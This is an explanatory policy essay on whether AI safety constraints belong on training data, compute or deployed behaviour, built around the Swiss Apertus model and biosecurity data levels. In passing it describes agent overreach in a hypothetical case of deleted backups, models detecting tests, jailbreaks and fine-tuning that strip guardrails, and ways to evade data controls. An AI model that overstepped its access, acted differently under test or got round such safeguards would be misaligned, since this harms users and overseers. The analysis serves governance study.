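# Where AI safety constraints can be placed: training data, computing power and deployed behaviour

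## The three places: training data, computing power and the deployed system

A safety constraint on artificial intelligence (AI) is a technical or legal limit meant to stop an AI system from causing serious harm. Such a constraint can apply in three places. It can limit the data a system learns from; for example, the owner of a collection of virus genomes can refuse to share it. It can limit the computing power used to train or run a system, as when a government bans the export of advanced AI chips. Or it can limit what the finished system does in use, for example by training it to refuse certain requests or by blocking its access to certain files. The three places differ in who can apply a constraint and in what the constraint changes.

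### One model from web pages to a newsroom

Apertus, a Swiss language model, is a useful example because its builders published nearly everything about it. A language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Two technical universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) and released it in September 2025. It is not among the strongest models, and its makers do not claim it is. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) document each step in *Apertus*, including ideas that failed.

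The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with advisers from over 30 countries and international bodies, divides the development of such a system into six stages: collecting and cleaning data, pretraining, post-training, integration into a usable system, release, and monitoring after release. Apertus has now gone through all six.

The training data for Apertus came mostly from web text crawled between 2013 and 2024, along with computer code and mathematics. Many site owners use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers what not to collect. The Apertus team fetched the January 2025 version of this file for the sites that contributed the most text (up to a million English-language domains and a million others). If a site's file blocked AI crawlers, the team deleted all of that site's text, including text from earlier years. This removed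 about 8% of the English tokens (the words or word fragments that models process) and 4% of those in other languages. The team also scored documents for toxicity in nine languages and removed the most toxic 5% in each.

This kind of removal, in which a developer takes chosen material out of its own training data, is called data filtering. Data access control restricts who may obtain a dataset, and a data holder or a state applies it before any developer trains. The robots.txt case is somewhere between the two, since the site owner states a wish that only takes effect if the developer honours it. Filtering and access control both change a model's capability, meaning what it can do if someone uses or prompts it to. None of the Apertus filters targeted weapons knowledge. The toxicity classifiers detected violent abuse and bias by race, sex, religion or disability, so Apertus provides no evidence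 on whether filtering can remove a dangerous skill.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model makes predictions through the whole body of text, and after each batch an algorithm slightly adjusts its weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections, to improve later predictions. The weights are the model, so anyone who copies the file has a copy of the model. The larger Apertus model has 70 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Training ran on up to 4,096 graphics processors and took 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations). A common rule of thumb, six operations per weight per token, gives 6.3 × 10²⁴. Researchers call computing power counted this way "compute".

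Several parties could constrain compute at this point. A chip maker could decline a sale or build limits into the hardware. CeSIA's *Governance Targets*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, describes such hardware limits alongside identity checks by cloud providers, the companies that rent out computing time. A state could forbid exports or set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which legal duties or a prohibition apply. The European Union's AI Act has a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, according to *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), which surveys such rules. Training Apertus took about two thirds of that amount.

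Without access to chips, the Swiss team could not have built Apertus at all. Compute constraints mainly change how many actors can build a model of a given size. They also limit general capability, but they cannot target a particular subject, because the same chips can train a model to translate or to write malware. Cost already limits who can build large models. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The Swiss case is unusual because CSCS both ran the machine and was a partner in the project, whereas a start-up that rents its chips depends on a separate company for access.

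After pretraining, a model can reliably do little except continue text. The developer's later training, called post-training, turns it into an assistant and shapes what it refuses. The Apertus team began with fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset, in this case about four million requests paired with good answers. Apertus and five other models then answered about 450,000 prompts, and a scoring model graded the answers. Each answer's reward was its rank against ten answers from Apertus itself, and training made Apertus more likely to write answers like the high-scoring ones. For politically or morally contested prompts, another language model, Qwen3-32B, graded each answer from 1 to 9 on how well it fit the Swiss AI Charter, eleven articles that the team based on Swiss constitutional values. The team also surveyed 163 Swiss residents about the charter.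 Of those who passed an attention check, 91% thought that chatbots should always follow the article on preventing harm.

This is a behaviour constraint imposed by the developer. Although the work happens before release, it targets what the model does in use. It acts on propensity, which is what a model tends to do, given what it can do. Choices about data still matter at this stage, sometimes in unintended ways. When the team removed examples with restrictive licences from one post-training set, purely for legal reasons, an unfinished version of the smaller Apertus fell from 0.538 to 0.391 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, while its score on a test of truthfulness rose from 0.486 to 0.518.

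The team then released Apertus as an open-weight model, which anyone may download, run and alter. This makes it harder to keep behaviour constraints in place. Hernández-Cano and colleagues accept that further training can remove any guardrail they put in, and they give this as a reason for filtering the data beforehand. They did not try to make the model resist jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) and left that job to whoever runs it. A safeguard's tamper resistance is how much data, compute and skill someone with the weights needs to undo it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own machines and answers requests from there, so most users never get the chance to tamper with them.

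People use a system, which includes more than a model. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and content filters. The deployer assembles and runs the system, and is often not the developer. Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026) announces that organisation as the official international deployer of Apertus 1.5, the July 2026 version. According to CSCS (2026), the canton of Ticino translates sensitive government documents with an in-house service built on Apertus, and the Basel news site Bajour runs the model on its own premises to prepare local political news and search years of parliamentary transcripts.

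Each time a journalist there asks the model a question, the computer performs inference, which means running the trained model to get an output. One answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute of a training run, but the model produces a great many answers. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, judged that inference already used most AI compute.

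The deployer can also constrain the model's behaviour. It writes the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before every request. The Apertus team supplies a recommended prompt with a summary of the charter, which the deployer can keep or rewrite. The deployer can also screen inputs and outputs, keep logs, close accounts and decide which tools to connect. Version 1.5 had extra training in using external tools, so a deployer can more easily build an agent on it. An agent is a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, such as searching, opening files or running code, with little supervision. Someone therefore has to decide which files the agent may open.

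Development can also return to an earlier stage. For version 1.5, the team resumed pretraining and trained the 70-billion-weight model on another 2 trillion tokens. If each token took as much compute as before, the total would be roughly 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, still under the European threshold.

### Three pairs that people confuse

Whether Apertus can write Romansh, Switzerland's fourth national language, is a question of capability, while whether it avoids posing as a doctor, as the charter says it should, is a question of propensity. Testers measure capability by pushing the model as hard as they can, and propensity by watching what it does under ordinary conditions. Both measurements are getting harder because, as Bengio and colleagues report, models more often distinguish a test from real use. Capability and propensity do not correspond one-to-one to the three places for constraints. CeSIA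 points out that training data shape both what a system can do and how it goes about it. Post-training for refusal mostly shifts propensity and leaves the capability in the weights. Locking a folder changes neither, but it keeps the agent out whatever its capabilities or propensities.

A technical constraint, such as a filter or a withheld chip, directly prevents something, while a law gives someone a reason to install the filter or withhold the chip. In 2023 an American executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. When the Trump administration repealed the order, the reporting duty ended but the chips worked as before. A law can also be triggered at one place and take effect at another. The AI Act's threshold is based on training compute, but the duties above it include risk assessments and safety measures for the resulting model. The Institute for Law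 & AI's *Mapping AI Policy* explains that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, require large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. The framework may describe filters, chip limits and refusals, but neither duty is itself one of these constraints.

Bengio and colleagues separate malicious use, in which a person uses a system to cause harm, from malfunctions, in which the system does something nobody wanted. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) cites a case of misuse from autumn 2025, when a Chinese state-sponsored group built elaborate software around Claude Code, a programming agent from the American company Anthropic. A malfunction would be an agent that deleted a colleague's backups when a user asked it to free some disk space. In the Swiss charter,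 Article 4 addresses misuse by having the model refuse harmful requests, and Article 10 addresses malfunctions by ruling out self-preservation and power-seeking.

This distinction affects where a constraint should be placed. Withholding virus data hinders someone who wants to make a weapon, but it does nothing about the deleted backups, which took only ordinary skills. A restriction on file access works whether the bad idea came from the user or the model. Misuse poses a further problem because many skills are dual-use, meaning they have both beneficial and harmful uses. The Institute for Law & AI compares a model to an electric motor, whose safety depends on what someone builds with it. A data constraint takes a dual-use skill away from defenders and attackers alike, while a deployer can try to tell them apart, though it may not succeed.

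### Where the division comes from, and where it blurs

The three places combine two older lists. In 2020 Ben Buchanan named data, algorithms and compute as the "AI triad", the technical inputs from which people make AI. Sastry and colleagues used the triad alongside a life cycle of design, training, enhancement (fine-tuning and similar work) and deployment, and treated each step as a possible point of intervention. Data and compute come from the triad, and the deployed system comes from the life cycle. Algorithms are not a separate place here. A better algorithm changes how much capability a given amount of compute produces, so it matters to anyone who sets a compute threshold. A training method that makes a model refuse requests changes the model's behaviour, so it belongs under the deployed system.

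The three places overlap because two are inputs and one is a stage. Running a model takes compute, just as training does, and models receive new information long after training ends. Goemans and colleagues use the term "non-model gains" for capability that comes from more compute at inference, tools and software around the model, or restricted assets such as classified data. These gains can be large. They cite a Qwen model with only 4 billion weights that performed on a par with o3-mini, a larger reasoning model from OpenAI, because of a new way of using compute at inference.

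Four cases therefore need a ruling:

- A model that looks up facts by web search falls under deployed behaviour, because the facts arrive during use and a limit on the search works the same however clean the training data were.
- Compute spent at inference counts as compute, although Ansari found that the training thresholds in the EU, American and British regimes are all silent on it.
- Training on another model's outputs, which engineers call distillation when the aim is to pass on abilities, counts as data, and Apertus itself learned partly from answers by Llama and Qwen models.
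- An agent's permission to open files falls under deployed behaviour, even when the files hold exactly the material that a developer filtered out of training.

From here on, any limit on what a running system may access, including web pages, files, tools and bank accounts, counts as a constraint on deployed behaviour. For example, a laboratory constrains deployed behaviour when it blocks its agent from a pathogen database, whereas the database's owner would be constraining training data by refusing to give the laboratory a copy to train on.

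## The general arguments for constraining early and for constraining late

A limit on training data or training compute takes effect before a model exists, and a limit on deployed behaviour takes effect afterwards. Choosing where to place a constraint therefore partly means choosing when it applies, and people disagree about the timing. PauseAI, a campaign group that wants to stop dangerous training runs, ranks rules on chips and algorithms as the safest in *4 Levels of AI safety regulation*, followed by rules on training runs, on release and, last, on use. Part of the reasoning is that rules on use only work if potentially millions of users obey them, while rules on release depend on a much smaller group of developers. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor come close to the opposite view in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), an essay in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology. They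 think defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, at the points where attackers use its output.

Positions like these draw on four arguments, which concern enforcement, irreversibility, precision and information. Each argument has a premise that holds for some risks but not for others.

### Chokepoints

Sastry and colleagues make the case for compute mainly on grounds of enforcement. As a list of premises it comes to this:

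1. A constraint reduces risk only if someone can enforce it.
2. Enforcement is easiest on an input that is detectable, excludable and quantifiable and that comes from few suppliers.
3. Compute has all four properties, and the other inputs to AI do not.
4. Dangerous AI systems need a lot of compute.
5. Therefore, constraints on AI should act on compute.

An input is detectable if outsiders can find out that someone has a lot of it. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling and needs an industrial building. An input is excludable if its holder can keep others from using it. Whoever has a chip can unplug it, and nobody else can use it while one customer is using its full capacity. Algorithms are different because anyone can use a published method. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm. An input is quantifiable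 if people can measure it and write a limit as a number. Inspectors can count chips and look up how many operations each performs per second. As for suppliers, the Institute for Law & AI reports that TSMC makes about 90% of advanced chips and that ASML makes all the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that the leading chip factories use.

Sastry and colleagues rate compute high on all four properties. They rate no other input, including data, high on any of them. They rate a finished model high only on concentration, because just a few tens of organisations work at the frontier. The ratings for compute fit a large new data centre better than chips that have already changed hands. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that smuggled chips may leave no trace in the financial and supply-chain records that investigators would use to find them. Satellite images can also show a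 data centre but not which models run inside it.

Demanding that constraints be enforceable is mostly reasonable. Ordinary law needs a defendant whom a court can reach, and the Institute for Law & AI notes that an AI harm may come from a foreign government, an anonymous user or an autonomous system. A rule that nobody can enforce may be worse than no rule, because it burdens those who comply and looks like oversight to everyone else.

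The claim that danger requires a lot of compute is weaker. AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took less than 10²³ FLOP to train, around a hundredth of what GPT-4 took. Developers also need less compute each year to reach a given level of capability. Barnett cites estimates of a 3-fold to 60-fold reduction per year. Something that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would take 10²³ in a little over four years at the slower rate, or in less than fourteen months at the faster one. Sastry and colleagues answer that the most capable models of any given year will still need the most compute. That helps if the danger comes from being ahead of everyone else's defences, but not if it begins at a fixed level of skill, such as being able to guide a beginner through making a virus, because the compute needed for that level keeps falling.

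The conclusion would not follow even if every premise were true, because the four properties determine how easily a state could stop someone from using chips, not whether stopping them would prevent any harm. Enforceability is a good reason to prefer one measure to another only when both are effective. A ban on chip exports holds up climate modelling and medical research along with weapons work, as the Institute for Law & AI observes. Sastry and colleagues claim much less than the fifth line does. They would reserve compute controls for harms so large that nobody could compensate the victims afterwards, and they would exempt consumer hardware, which would leave almost all chips unregulated (AI chips for data centres were fewer than one in 400,000 of the chips made in 2022).

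Concentration also has drawbacks. A government that controls access to large amounts of compute gains power over an input that much of the economy needs, and Sastry and colleagues worry that companies could capture that power or that officials could use it to suppress dissent. Buyers who lose access also look for ways around the restrictions. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that chip controls may have pushed the Chinese developer DeepSeek towards more efficient methods, which would mean that the controls weakened the chokepoint they relied on. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* calls nonproliferation, the policy of keeping dangerous capabilities out of the wrong hands, brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint. This is a fair objection to relying on a chokepoint alone, but it has less force when the chokepoint is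 one defence among several.

### Irreversibility

Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, starts from what would happen once a catastrophically dangerous model existed:

1. People can copy a model's weights at almost no cost.
2. Nobody can verify that every copy has gone.
3. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it.
4. So anyone who wants to prevent the use of a dangerous model has to watch a very large number of small computers.
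5. Therefore, states must prevent the training of such models in the first place.

The premises about copying are the best supported. The weights of the top open models come to about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary external drive. Training multiplies the copies, because developers spread the weights over many chips and save checkpoints (snapshots of the unfinished model). Even tamper-proof logs of all this would not prove that the weights were gone, because someone with access to the hardware might recover them from physical traces such as its power use, and the developer is better placed to do so than any outsider. A state that deleted a model would therefore have no way to prove it to a rival.

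According to Barnett, training a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) takes 10,000 or 100,000 graphics processors, while running it takes a single cluster of only a few. If "a few" means eight, a common number for one server, the processors that trained the model could later run between 1,250 and 12,500 copies at once, and a thief would need only eight to run a stolen copy.

This comparison is between a training run and one running copy. A company that serves the public needs thousands of chips, so its data centres are about as easy to find as those used for training. Small users are harder to find, and Sastry and colleagues argue that the harm a model does may be far out of proportion to the scale on which someone runs it. One person with one copy might design a pathogen and send the design to others.

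Barnett names two developments that would narrow the difference between training and use. If developers learn to train a model across many small, scattered clusters, training becomes nearly as hard to detect as use. The other is inference scaling, in which a model performs better by running longer on each problem. Use then requires more hardware, which could make enforcement easier, since anyone who wanted the dangerous level of performance might also need a large cluster.

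This conclusion is hard to act on. To prevent the training of a dangerous model, a state has to recognise the danger before the model exists, and Barnett concedes that nobody knows what a system will be able to do before it is trained. There are also no clear "points of no return", so he recommends acting early and conservatively, and preparing for a possible ceiling on training compute. His category of dangerous systems is broad, covering any system that could substantially help to build a harmful one or that someone could modify into one. A rule that caught all of these in advance would probably also stop many models that would have hurt nobody.

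One defence of such a rule is that a government can lift a needless ban but cannot recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. This is right about the weights, but it leaves out the harm the ban does while it lasts. That harm can also be irreversible, as when a patient dies waiting for a treatment that the ban delayed.

The choice between early and late constraints also depends on how much certainty is needed. The developer of a closed model can withdraw it or tighten its limits at any time. The irreversible step is losing the weights, through release or theft, which may happen long after training or never. The demand to prevent training altogether makes most sense between rival states, since each wants proof of what the other has done. Barnett accepts that comprehensive monitoring of training is less useful to governments that would settle for much less assurance.

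Engineers in older industries have a more modest rule in favour of acting early. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard order of preference, which is to make the product inherently safe, then add guards, then give instructions. A press too weak to crush a hand is safer than a strong press behind a cage, which is safer than one with only a warning sign. The order depends on the assumption that built-in properties last, while guards fail and people ignore instructions.

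Data filtering looks like inherently safe design, but Ziosi and colleagues are unsure how far the analogy goes. Early evidence suggests that filtering can keep complex scientific knowledge out of a model, but not simpler tendencies such as toxicity. They have a similar worry about unlearning, which is training meant to erase knowledge from a finished model, because attackers can often restore that knowledge. A measure that looks built in may still fail, and it then does further harm by having encouraged people to release a model they would otherwise have withheld.

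### Precision

Narayanan and Kapoor start from the use of a model, and their reasoning leads away from early constraints:

1. Whether an output causes harm usually depends on who uses it and for what.
2. A model, like anyone who sets a limit before the model is in use, lacks this information.
3. A constraint that ignores this information will miss harmful uses, block harmless ones, or both.
4. Therefore, constraints should bear on use.

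Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email to trick someone into opening a harmful link or file. In their own small tests, they found that language models could write persuasive phishing emails tailored to a particular person. The text of such an email may be ordinary, mentioning a deadline and asking the recipient to open an attachment. The harm is in the attachment, which the model never receives, so a model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. A mail scanner, however, can examine the attachment. Propaganda poses a similar problem for the model, because a propagandist can ask for an accurate summary of the news and add the misleading context later.

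In this sense, they hold that safety is not a property of a model. They argue that the question of whether a model is safe usually has no answer until someone specifies the setting. They apply this claim mainly to misuse and less strongly to accidents, which seems right. When an agent deletes a colleague's backups, it may well have access to evidence that the files matter, and better training could help.

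They also allow exceptions. A model should refuse to make sexual images of children, because these are harmful however they are used. At first they listed nonconsensual intimate images of adults as another exception, but they withdrew it when a reader pointed out that a model cannot know whether the person consented. They still think that refusing all nudes is a worthwhile trade, whereas refusing all emails is not. Both refusals ignore context, so the dispute becomes one about what legitimate users lose rather than about principle.

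A small calculation makes the trade explicit. Suppose that a fraction p of the people who ask for a capability would misuse it, that each misuse does harm H, and that each legitimate use brings a benefit B. Withholding the capability from everyone is then worthwhile when

p × H > (1 − p) × B.

H should include only the harm that would not have happened anyway, which Narayanan and Kapoor call marginal risk. Suppose one email in ten thousand is a phishing email that costs its victim $1,000. The expected harm is then ten cents per email, and help with writing is probably worth more than that. But suppose one user in a million would use some skill to kill a million people. The expected harm is then one death per user, and hardly any legitimate use could make up for it.

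This leaves room for the argument in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (Cullen, 2024) that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its setting. People who defend early constraints often add that some capabilities are dangerous in almost any hands. This can mean that nearly every use is harmful, as with sexual images of children. It can also mean that nearly every use is harmless but the rare exception is terrible enough to outweigh the rest, which is the usual worry about designing pathogens. The Institute for Law & AI considers harm that is recognisable without context to be rare, and counts even detailed knowledge of virology as dual-use. The case for withholding that knowledge therefore depends on the size of the harm, H.

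The size of H is an empirical question. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2024 that instructions for making pathogens were already on the internet and that the hard part was getting materials, growing cultures without killing them, and spreading the result. They allowed that AI might help with these steps too. A model that gives substantial help in the laboratory would raise both the harm and the number of people able to cause it, so their example needs rechecking with each generation of models, even if their reasoning stays the same.

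A late constraint is only as precise as the information available to whoever applies it. The Institute for Law & AI notes that large online platforms process billions of transactions, so an error rate of one in a thousand would mean a million wrong decisions for every billion. Deployers may lack the money or the motive to look closely. When someone runs an open-weight model at home, there is no separate deployer, and the only remaining checks come from outsiders such as the mail scanner or the chemical supplier. The Institute borrows a principle from the law of negligence and similar wrongs, that responsibility should go to the party able to prevent the harm at the lowest cost. For false medical advice, that party could be the developer, the deployer, the platform that spread the advice, or the user who relied on it without checking.

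### Information

The remaining argument is for patience:

1. Before a system is in use, people can only base a constraint on a prediction of harm.
2. Once the system is in use, they can base it on harm they have observed.
3. Predictions about a technology with so many uses are often wrong, and broad limits based on them are costly.
4. Therefore, it is better to respond to harms as they appear.

It is difficult to predict what a model will be able to do. Researchers can forecast fairly well how its average error in guessing the next word will fall as its developer adds compute, but Sastry and colleagues warn that this is a poor guide to particular skills, which can appear unexpectedly. Some researchers attribute part of the surprise to tests that give no credit for a nearly correct answer. Observation after release provides much more evidence, but only if somebody keeps records and shares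 them. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that an analyst reviewing a suspicious account can read hundreds of requests together and may have an actual attack to compare them with, while a model deciding on one request has neither. They also complained that developers published too little for anyone to judge how well such reviews worked.

Constraints applied late can still prevent harm. The Institute for Law & AI distinguishes prevention from response, and this distinction differs from the one between early and late constraints. For example, blocking an agent's access to a folder comes late in a system's life but still prevents harm. Legal liability serves as both prevention and response, since the threat of it makes companies more careful beforehand and it compensates victims afterwards. A developer can also test a finished model before release, which gives better information than a forecast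 without waiting for someone to be harmed.

When people wait for harm before acting, the result depends on how quickly the harm occurs and whether anyone can repair it. Biased loan decisions accumulate slowly enough for regulators to notice and correct them. A cyberattack on a power grid, or a fake video in the last days of an election campaign, leaves almost no time to respond. Developers initially bear the cost of prevention and usually pass it on to customers, but if nobody acts until after the harm, the cost falls first on victims, who must then find a lawyer and prove their case. Many never will, especially when each person's loss is too small to justify a lawsuit. Learning from experience also requires repeated incidents, which would be unacceptable if those incidents were catastrophes.

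Early constraints can also draw on observed harm, though with a delay, so the contrast between prediction and observation is less sharp than the premises imply. Sastry and colleagues want regulators to review compute controls at least once a year. They cite the American programme for dangerous pathogens and toxins as a possible template; the responsible agency must by law review that programme's list at least every two years. Similarly, a company that finds that criminals are getting help from its current model can change the training data for the next one.

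Some critics of early constraints would rather make targets harder to hurt. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner takes seriously the prospect that AI will let malicious people kill thousands or millions, but she expects strict nonproliferation to be ineffective and damaging to freedom, and prefers resilience. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience as the overall approach to catastrophic risks. This could mean better ventilation in buildings, faster vaccine development, or AI systems that find and repair flaws in software. The Institute for Law & AI also recommends strengthening defences where possible, but makes an exception for nuclear weapons, because there is no adequate defence against them and restricting access is the only option. A good part of the disagreement over AI seems to depend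 on whether engineered pathogens are more like software flaws, which defenders can repair, or more like nuclear weapons.

### Criteria for comparing constraints

The four arguments and the objections to them yield six criteria:

- Enforceability: whether someone can detect a breach and stop it, even when the person responsible is beyond the reach of a court.
- Precision: how well the constraint separates harmful uses from harmless ones.
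- Durability: how long it holds up against copying, further training, better algorithms and deliberate evasion.
- Timing: whether it takes effect before the harm is irreversible, and how much people can know by then.
- Cost to legitimate use: what researchers, businesses and ordinary users lose.
- Effect on concentration of power: who gains control over others through the constraint, and what limits that control.

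## Restricting access to dangerous data

Restricting access to data is the earliest of these constraints. For example, a laboratory can keep its measurements off the public internet, or a data vendor can refuse to sell to a buyer who will not give a name. Refusing only helps if nobody else passes the data on.

### Why data is hard to control

Sastry and colleagues did not rate data high on any of the properties that make compute easy to police. Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur (2024) explain why in *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models*. Data is non-rival, meaning that one developer's use of a dataset does not leave less of it for others. It is often non-excludable, because an owner can do little to restrict access to a file once it is online. Data is as easy to copy as a model's weights and as hard to recall. It is also easy to hide, because a dataset can cross a border on a hard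 drive or over an encrypted connection.

Data is hard to control once it has left its owner, but a laboratory can restrict access to a dataset that exists only on its own server about as easily as access to a chip, because it can decline to share it. Access controls therefore have to work before the data gets out or when it changes hands. Hausenloy and colleagues trace these transfers along a supply chain. It runs from the people who produce data, through organisations such as Common Crawl that gather web pages in bulk and vendors such as Scale AI that sell prepared datasets, to the developers who train on the result.

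A producer of dangerous material can add a canary token, a unique random string, to mark it. The producer registers the string with a regulator, the regulator tells developers about it in confidence, and developers must scan their training data and discard any document that contains it. The scan takes little computing power because it only looks for exact strings, but it is easy to evade by deleting the string from a copy. The register must also stay secret, because people could use the tokens to find dangerous documents.

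Data vendors would have to verify the identity of anyone buying a large quantity of data, or certain kinds of it, as banks verify customers to prevent money laundering. They would also keep records for the government. Developers of the largest models would report the contents of their pretraining and fine-tuning datasets to an auditor, who could then notice a dataset that the developer should not have, although reporting alone does not restrict access. Researchers are working on ways to prove which data a model learned from, which would let the auditor check the report. Developers and vendors would have to guard datasets as carefully as model weights, because a thief who has a model's training data may be able to train a similar model.

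Hausenloy and colleagues would start with canary tokens, which need little new regulation, followed by reporting and identity checks. They would add compulsory security and compulsory filtering by developers only if necessary.

These measures mostly bind identifiable organisations with something to lose. Someone who fine-tunes an open-weight model at home on a file from a public website buys nothing, reports to nobody and does not scan for tokens, so stopping that person requires keeping the file off the website.

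### Biosecurity Data Levels

There is a detailed proposal for restricting access to dangerous biological data. Some AI models learn from DNA and protein sequences much as language models learn from text, and biosecurity researchers worry that such a model could help someone design a virus that spreads more easily or evades immunity. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) sorts pathogen data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) according to what a model could learn from it. The name resembles that of laboratory biosafety levels, but the two scales do not correspond. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) presents a short version of the proposal to a wider scientific readership in the journal *Science*.

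| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Who gets access | Main technical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below | Everyone | None required; monitoring is optional |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals and plants) | Users under managed access | Access logs, download limits, alerts for unusual behaviour |
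| BDL-2 | How viruses from families that could cause animal pandemics cross between species, survive in the environment or escape detection | Users with an accredited identity | The above, plus hardware keys, watermarks and monitoring across institutions |
| BDL-3 | How viruses from families likely to infect humans spread, cause disease, evade immunity or resist treatment | Users with approval for a particular use | The above, plus trusted research environments and decoy data |
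| BDL-4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses worse than the known natural forms | Users who pass screening beforehand | The above, plus a full record of the data's origin, and facial recognition |

The vast majority of biological data would sit at BDL-0 and stay open. BDL-1 would cover the genetic sequences of viruses and the shapes of their proteins. The higher levels are mainly for functional data, or measurements of what a virus does. Bloomfield and colleagues rank functional data higher because cells and bodies are so complex and noisy that a genome alone is a poor guide to how a virus will behave. They call their examples for each level preliminary.

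Several of the technical measures come from computer security. A data provider can watermark genetic data because different three-letter stretches of DNA code for the same building block of a protein. By choosing among them, the provider can write a hidden pattern into its copy without changing the protein, and later use the pattern to trace a leak. Nobody yet knows how to make such a pattern reliably survive editing, and a thief might plant one to frame somebody else. Decoys are fake records with a subtle biological impossibility, such as a protein that could not fold. They raise an alarm when someone opens them, but an honest researcher might build on one. Bloomfield and colleagues also list confidential computing, in which special hardware hides the data even from the system's administrators, but they warn that hiding data throughout a research project may be impossible.

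The most important measure at BDL-3 and BDL-4 is the trusted research environment (TRE). In a TRE, researchers send their code to the data instead of downloading the data and analysing it on their own machines, as they normally would. The code runs on isolated machines that accept no connections from the internet, and only results that pass a risk check may leave. Health researchers already work this way with patient records, for example through OpenSAFELY in England.

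Training an AI model in a TRE is harder than running statistics there because it takes far more computing power, and the health environments have no record of handling large training runs. A trained model can also reveal more than a table of averages, which shows little about any one patient. The model's weights contain much of what it learned and sometimes exact pieces of the data. Bloomfield and colleagues would therefore stop researchers from taking away the raw weights of models trained on highly hazardous material. Otherwise a single approved user could publish the weights and give everyone the capability the access rule was meant to withhold.

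Someone also has to decide which data belongs at which level. Bloomfield and colleagues want the US Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules, which would bind private companies as well as government grantees. A scientist would classify a dataset before collecting it, a committee would check the classification by a fixed deadline, and the scientist could appeal. The deadline and the right to appeal are meant to avoid problems seen at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, whose committees can take months to decide on requests for human genetic data and offer almost no way to appeal.

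The framework leaves out two large groups of data: data that already exists, and data on any pathogen causing a significant outbreak, for which governments would lift the restrictions.

### Whether data is the scarce ingredient

Bloomfield and colleagues argue that data controls may be unusually effective where computing power and code are widely available. Someone who wants to build a biological model can download the code and rent the chips. *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (Rivera, 2025) puts the training compute of RFdiffusion, a program that designs new proteins, at 2.14 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about one thirty-thousandth of what Apertus took. A limit on compute would therefore have to cover very small users to stop a model like this. Measuring how a virus behaves takes expertise, money and a suitable laboratory. If a dangerous model requires those measurements, the people who make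 them control the only input that is hard to get.

Restricting access works only if models need the restricted data. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) expects biological AI tools to go on learning from large datasets, and models trained without viral data have done worse on tasks involving viruses. But the experiments that Bloomfield and colleagues cite for this removed or added sequences and proteins, which belong at BDL-1. They support the claim that viral data matters but do not show that functional data matters most, which is the assumption behind the strictest controls. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models already predict the fitness of viruses from sequences alone, and that the framework will need revision if models can generalise well enough from large amounts of such data. They ask for experiments that add or remove one kind of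 data at a time.

Restricting access also works only if the data is not already public. The usual objection, made in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, is that nobody can recall high-risk data once it is on the open web. Jaime Yassif, writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit, agrees that taking down existing data would probably be futile, and adds that it could harm public health systems that rely on the data. But she argues that most of the data needed to train future biological models does not exist yet. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a blog post on the National Academies' report, gives some support for this, stating that good datasets are scarce outside a few areas such as protein sequences and structures.

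The reply is more convincing for BDL-3 and BDL-4 than for BDL-1. Public archives already hold huge numbers of viral sequences, so restricting new ones at BDL-1 would leave a would-be attacker with nearly everything a general model needs. There is more left to protect at BDL-3 and BDL-4, where a large, well-organised dataset may still be years away. Even there, a small published dataset may be enough to fine-tune a model that has learned the general patterns elsewhere. The case for restricting data at these upper levels depends heavily on how much functional data such fine-tuning takes, which is an empirical question.

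Finally, restricting data works only if nothing else can replace it. Synthetic data, which a model generates, is the most general way around an access rule, because a developer can produce it in private without buying or downloading anything. Generated data can teach a model something new when there is an easy way to check it. For example, a chess program that knows only the rules can become very strong by playing against itself, because the rules settle who won each game. Hausenloy and colleagues are therefore too hasty in reasoning that a model without a dangerous capability could not generate the data to teach that capability, and that the danger therefore comes from models outside the rules.

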